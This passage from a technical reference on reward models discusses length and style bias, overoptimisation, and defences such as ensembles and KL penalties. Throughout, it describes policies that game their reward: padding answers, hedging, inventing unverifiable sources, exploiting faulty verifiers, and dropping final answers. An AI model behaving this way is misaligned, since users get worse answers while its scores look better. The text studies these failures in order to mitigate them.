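| −0.6 | 7.1 points | about 190 |

A couple of hundred pairs would thus reveal a reversal. Near the break-even point, detecting one would take impractically many pairs, but a wrong choice there reduces accuracy only slightly. The labels must come from people who judge quality without favouring length.

### What RM-Bench adds, and who ran the tests

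A method may raise accuracy on RM-Bench's hardest level by reducing the reward model's bonus for style or by improving its judgement of content. Results on the other levels can help separate these explanations. A smaller style bonus should lower accuracy on the easiest level, where the correct answer has the favoured style. Better judgement should raise accuracy on every level, including the middle one, where both answers have the same style.

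DynaCF seems to do some of both. The table gives the style bonus implied by each model's published accuracies, assuming that the score difference due to content follows a normal distribution and that style adds or subtracts a fixed bonus. Bonuses are measured in standard deviations of the content difference. The first three models are public reward models that Liu and colleagues list for comparison, and the last column gives overall accuracy on RewardBench 2.

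| Reward model | RM-Bench, easiest | RM-Bench, hardest | Implied style bonus | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 78.0% | 54.9% | 0.32 | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 46.6% | 0.66 | 73.1% |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 53.0% | 0.46 | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 91.3% | 41.3% | 0.79 | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 0.67 | 66.1% |
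| Qwen3-8B, standard | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0.65 | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 0.60 | 68.0% |

By this estimate, DynaCF removes only about 15% of the style bonus from the smaller model and 8% from the larger. This reduction accounts for roughly half of DynaCF's gain on the hardest level, and better judgement of content accounts for the rest.

The public models differ from the Qwen3 models in training data, size and design, so the table can't show why two of them have a smaller bonus. It does show that those other choices can matter more than DynaCF's reweighting. The DynaCF models have the highest overall accuracy on RM-Bench, at 73.1% and 74.2%, but they score 5 to 10 points below the public models on RewardBench 2, so doing well on a benchmark about style doesn't guarantee doing well on a broader one.

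Every gain in the table of reward-model results was reported by the researchers who proposed the method. Tests by rival researchers provide a partial check. In the mathematics experiments of Yang and colleagues, accuracy on outside sets was 83.2% for ODIN and 83.6% for the kernel penalty from Wang and colleagues, compared with 83.0% for the standard model. On shoe reviews, Ng and colleagues found that the kernel penalty raised the lowest accuracy by only 3 points. Wang and colleagues reported a 15-point gain for its conditional version, but they used a much larger model and a different measure.

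Results that researchers report for a competing method probably understate what it can do, because they have little reason to tune it well and may be testing it in settings it wasn't designed for. Results from the method's own designers probably overstate what it can do. In a fairer comparison, people with no method of their own would train every candidate on the same preference pairs and backbone, then report accuracy both with a specified correlation reversed and on new data.

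## What happens when a policy is optimised against the separated reward

People choose a test set without knowing which mistakes a particular reward model makes. Training a policy against the reward model exposes those mistakes, because the policy learns to write more of whatever scores well. Its answers also move away from the reward model's training data as it learns. A bonus for length that did little harm on the test set's fixed pairs can then account for most of what the policy learns.

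### The cheapest way to raise the score

The worked example shows how this happens (the calculations in this part are this reference's own). Its standard reward model puts a weight of 0.561 on quality and 0.263 on length. Suppose that a policy can raise the quality of its answers by $q$ and their length by $\ell$, that both changes have quadratic costs, and that length costs a tenth of what quality costs, since padding an answer is easier than getting more of it right. Leaving aside the error in measured quality for now, the policy maximises

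$$0.561\,q+0.263\,\ell-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(q^2+0.1\,\ell^2)$$

where $\beta$ is the price of change. The best choice is $q=0.561/\beta$ and $\ell=2.63/\beta$. Quality then adds $0.315/\beta$ to the score and length adds $0.692/\beta$, so about 69% of the gain in reward comes from length. Each feature's contribution is proportional to its weight squared divided by its cost, which is why a feature with less than half the weight can supply most of the gain.

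If $\beta$ stays the same, deleting the length term stops the padding and leaves the improvement in quality unchanged. If the developer instead fixes the total KL divergence from the reference policy, padding uses up part of that budget. A policy that uses the whole budget for quality improves it by 1.00, while one that also pads improves it by 0.56.

This result depends on the penalties for changing length and quality. They match those a KL penalty would apply if the starting policy's answers had ten times as much variance in length as in quality, with no correlation between the two. If its answers instead had the spread and the 0.6 correlation of the training data, the score with length would give about 4% more quality than the score without it at the same divergence, because longer answers would tend to be better. Removing length therefore helps when a policy can write longer answers without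 writing better ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues more generally that the effect of a score's error depends on how the error relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours. For the same reason, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy on whose outputs the learned and true rewards correlate.

### Overoptimisation curves

Too much padding makes answers worse. Suppose it reduces an answer's value to readers by $0.02\,\ell^2$, and the developer lowers the penalty for changing the policy step by step.

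| Price of change $\beta$ | Gain in score, length rewarded | True improvement, length rewarded | True improvement, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.57 | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.03 | 2.24 |

The score keeps rising while the answers first improve and then lose nearly everything they had gained. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised against the smaller ones. One method was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold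 score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The first curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and then falls. The true improvement in the table has the same form, since $d$ there is proportional to $1/\beta$.

The fall in the true score requires something other than random error, such as errors that the policy can seek out. Gao and colleagues show that if the learned score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true score rises less than the learned score during optimisation but never falls. With the error variance of 0.5 from the worked example, two thirds of each gain in measured quality would be real.

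More preference data delays the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. The limit is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$, so optimising beyond $K\approx\log M$ brings no further benefit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold scores, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$, but $\log M$ did almost as well at 99.0%. These experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy. The theory also assumes that each response has an independent reward, so it cannot represent a feature,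 such as length, that many responses share.

The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score of a policy trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while its training score climbed to 72%.

### ODIN's policies at equal length

Of the methods that separate out a named feature, *ODIN* has the most thorough policy tests. Both GPT-4 and human judges preferred its policies to standard ones with similar answer lengths. The human judges' preference grew as the answers got longer.

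Standard benchmarks offer a check that doesn't depend on a preference for long answers. Chen and colleagues compared ODIN's policies with standard ones on four benchmarks, at average answer lengths of 230, 245 and 260 tokens. ODIN's policy scored higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons, always by less than a point. The standard policy scored slightly higher in the other two, both at 260 tokens. The most consistent difference was on TruthfulQA, where ODIN's policies scored 34.6 to 34.7%, the standard ones 33.7 to 33.9%, and the starting model 32.7%.

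These results show that removing length from the reward let the policy learn more of something else that judges valued. They are weaker evidence about overoptimisation. Chen and colleagues trained for 702 steps, evaluated a few checkpoints from each run, and kept the best policy at each length. This measures what a developer can achieve with careful tuning, but not whether quality would fall if training continued. GPT-4 may also share other biases with the reward model, such as favouring a confident tone, and matching lengths does not remove those.

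*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation and related methods. Correcting for length did not reduce it and may have made it worse. The policy presumably had other easy features to exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score responses highly if they contained apologies, a feature few developers would have thought to list.

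### A small preference for hedging

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Discretizing Reward Models* how a minority of spurious preferences can dominate a policy's behaviour. They built training pairs for a reward model from instruction-following tasks. In most pairs, one answer was correct, the other was wrong, and both had the same tone. In the rest, the answers were equally correct or equally wrong, and the label favoured the one with more hedging, such as "possibly" and "maybe". They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the reward model's scores.

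When hedging pairs made up 20% of the data, the policy first improved at its tasks, then hedged more and more and got worse at them. Asked a riddle whose answer might be a casino, it began with a sensible reply and ended up adding "possibly" to nearly every clause. With 10% hedging pairs, its answers still became less correct, but it hedged less extremely.

A split that relies on preference labels would probably not have prevented this, because in the hedging pairs only hedging predicts the label. A method like ODIN could have removed the effect of hedging by counting hedging words, but only if someone had already noticed the problem.

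Viswanathan and colleagues change the scores but not the representation. They run the reward model several times on each answer, randomly switching off a few of its connections each time, to estimate roughly how uncertain the score is. They group answers whose scores are probably close together, then replace each score with the rank of its group. The policy learns by comparing several of its own answers to the same prompt. If one answer has an extra "maybe", it and a similar answer without it usually get the same reward, so training doesn't encourage more hedging. In the experiment, this limited hedging and preserved correctness. Clipping, a simpler method that caps extreme scores, worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

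Reward models often give equally good answers very different scores, which is the reason to merge scores. When the prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one public reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles. Jack Sock, who didn't win one, got −18.8. But merging can also hide real differences. For a reward model called GRM, merging raised the share of equally good pairs treated as equal from 41.4% to 78.5%, but lowered the share of unequal pairs ranked correctly from 97.0% to 82.6%.

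In further tests with four public reward models, merging improved the policy by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never worsened it by that much. However, this threshold can hide large losses when runs vary widely. In one comparison, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run failed, but the drop was still within one standard deviation. All the policies started from the same base model and used the same learning algorithm.

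### Failures that separation cannot reach

A reward model can ignore every spurious feature and still omit a causal one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If its reward counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning the attic is worth rewarding. InfoRM's policy exploited a similar gap when it stopped giving final answers to mathematics problems, whereas CausalRM's policy, trained on a score that did respond to the final answer, improved on its starting model.

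The measure of quality can also be manipulated. Its error in the worked example was random noise, but a policy may be able to produce errors deliberately, for instance by inventing a source that the reward model can't check. If an invented source raises measured quality as much as a real improvement does and takes a tenth of the effort, ten elevenths of the gain in score, or 91%, comes from invention (this reference's calculation). This happens even though the score has no length term. Splitting the score further, to separate invention from real quality, would require data in which invented and real sources lead to different labels.

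Such data don't exist if the annotators can't tell the difference either, or if they like the flaw, as they may like extra length. The policy will then give people what they chose in the pairs, which may be worse than what they would choose with more time.

Training also does little to constrain the scores of responses that never occur in the training data. If the starting policy would write a strange response once in a million attempts, a dataset of 100,000 responses probably contains no example of it, so an error in its score has almost no effect on measured accuracy. A policy that always wrote this response would have a KL divergence of $\ln 10^6\approx13.8$ from the starting policy. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 1.38 points, and an error larger than that makes the switch worthwhile (again, this reference's calculation). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*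 (2026) has a similar example with three possible outputs. The worst has a probability of only 2% but the highest reward, so the reward looks informative until optimisation concentrates on that output.

Finally, some rewards have no learned embedding to split. Developers often train models for programming or mathematics on the result of a test or a checking program. If a policy learns to pass without solving the problem, the fault is in the test or program. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a KL penalty can limit how much more often the policy exploits such errors than the reference policy did. But the penalty does not depend on which answers are correct, so it restrains good changes as well as bad ones.

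### How safe a learned reward can be in theory

Skalse and colleagues ask when a learned reward would be safe to optimise without limit. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. They prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, the only rewards that can't be hacked are those that value all policies equally and those that rank them exactly as the true reward does.

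A small example (not theirs) shows why this is so demanding. Suppose that answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and that a reward model scores them 2, 0.5 and 0, which orders every pair correctly. A policy that always writes B has a true value of 1 and a score of 0.5. A policy that writes A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time averages 0.8 on both, so the worse policy gets the higher score. A reward can therefore be hackable even with 100% pairwise accuracy and no spurious features, because it gets the differences in value between answers wrong.

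The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies with some "volume", meaning that small adjustments in every direction stay inside the set. It still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the learned reward are considered. But if the set of policies is finite, useful rewards that can't be hacked always exist. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a reward as hackable if a single harmful change in policy exists, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every policy, but it doesn't show how often hacking occurs.

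*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the more practical case of optimisation with a KL penalty. The outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur in the reward. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward by occasionally producing huge errors, while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no more useful. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can make the policy arbitrarily useful.

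The tests in *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggest that current reward models fall into the safer of these two cases. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary text were approximately normal, and a search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest scores. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* also argues that the independence condition fails in practice. A learned bonus for padding violates it, because padding affects both the error and the value of an answer. Separation could bring a reward model closer to meeting the condition by removing errors of this sort, though nobody has shown that an existing method makes the remaining error independent.

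### Ensembles and penalties on leaving the starting policy

Two older defences, ensembles and the KL penalty, leave the representation as it is.

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, which reduces the errors on which they disagree. Averaging five models with independent errors would cut the error variance in the worked example from 0.5 to 0.1. But if all five learned from the same pairs, they and their average would have the same weights on quality and length. Length would still supply 69% of the gain in score under the costs used earlier. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found a limit of this kind with human preference data, where ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several real cases of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models together judged a policy's mathematics. Late in training, their combined reward kept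 rising while accuracy fell, as also happened with a single judge.

A KL penalty has a different weakness, since it penalises distance from the starting policy regardless of direction. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early, because the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty prevented excessive length, but the answers also improved less. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any penalty weight would rank a truly good policy above both a safe starting policy and a hacking policy in four small simulated worlds. With a KL penalty and one type of policy, such a weight existed in all ten runs of one world and in no runs of the other three. With another type, it existed in four or five of the ten runs in two worlds and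 in no runs of the other two.

How a developer applies the penalty may also matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. In theory, $k$ such stages should have the same optimum as a single stage with a penalty $k$ times weaker. The learned reward was similar in both cases, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements.

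Separation mostly complements these defences. If the method works, it removes an error that ensemble members share. It also changes what a policy does with a given KL budget. In the example with a fixed budget, the policy improved quality by 1.00 instead of 0.56 once length no longer affected the reward. The remaining errors would still require an ensemble or a penalty. Miao and colleagues also describe robust reward models and penalties on the policy as complementary, and adding their penalty on unusual answers further improved InfoRM's policies.

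A better reward model can sometimes make a KL penalty unnecessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. Policies trained on an ordinary reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but policies trained on the pessimistic reward reportedly didn't need it. Separating the reward doesn't prevent overestimation by itself, because the causal part can still score an unfamiliar answer too highly.

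Developers can also collect fresh human judgements of the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model on them, which covers regions the original pairs missed. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.
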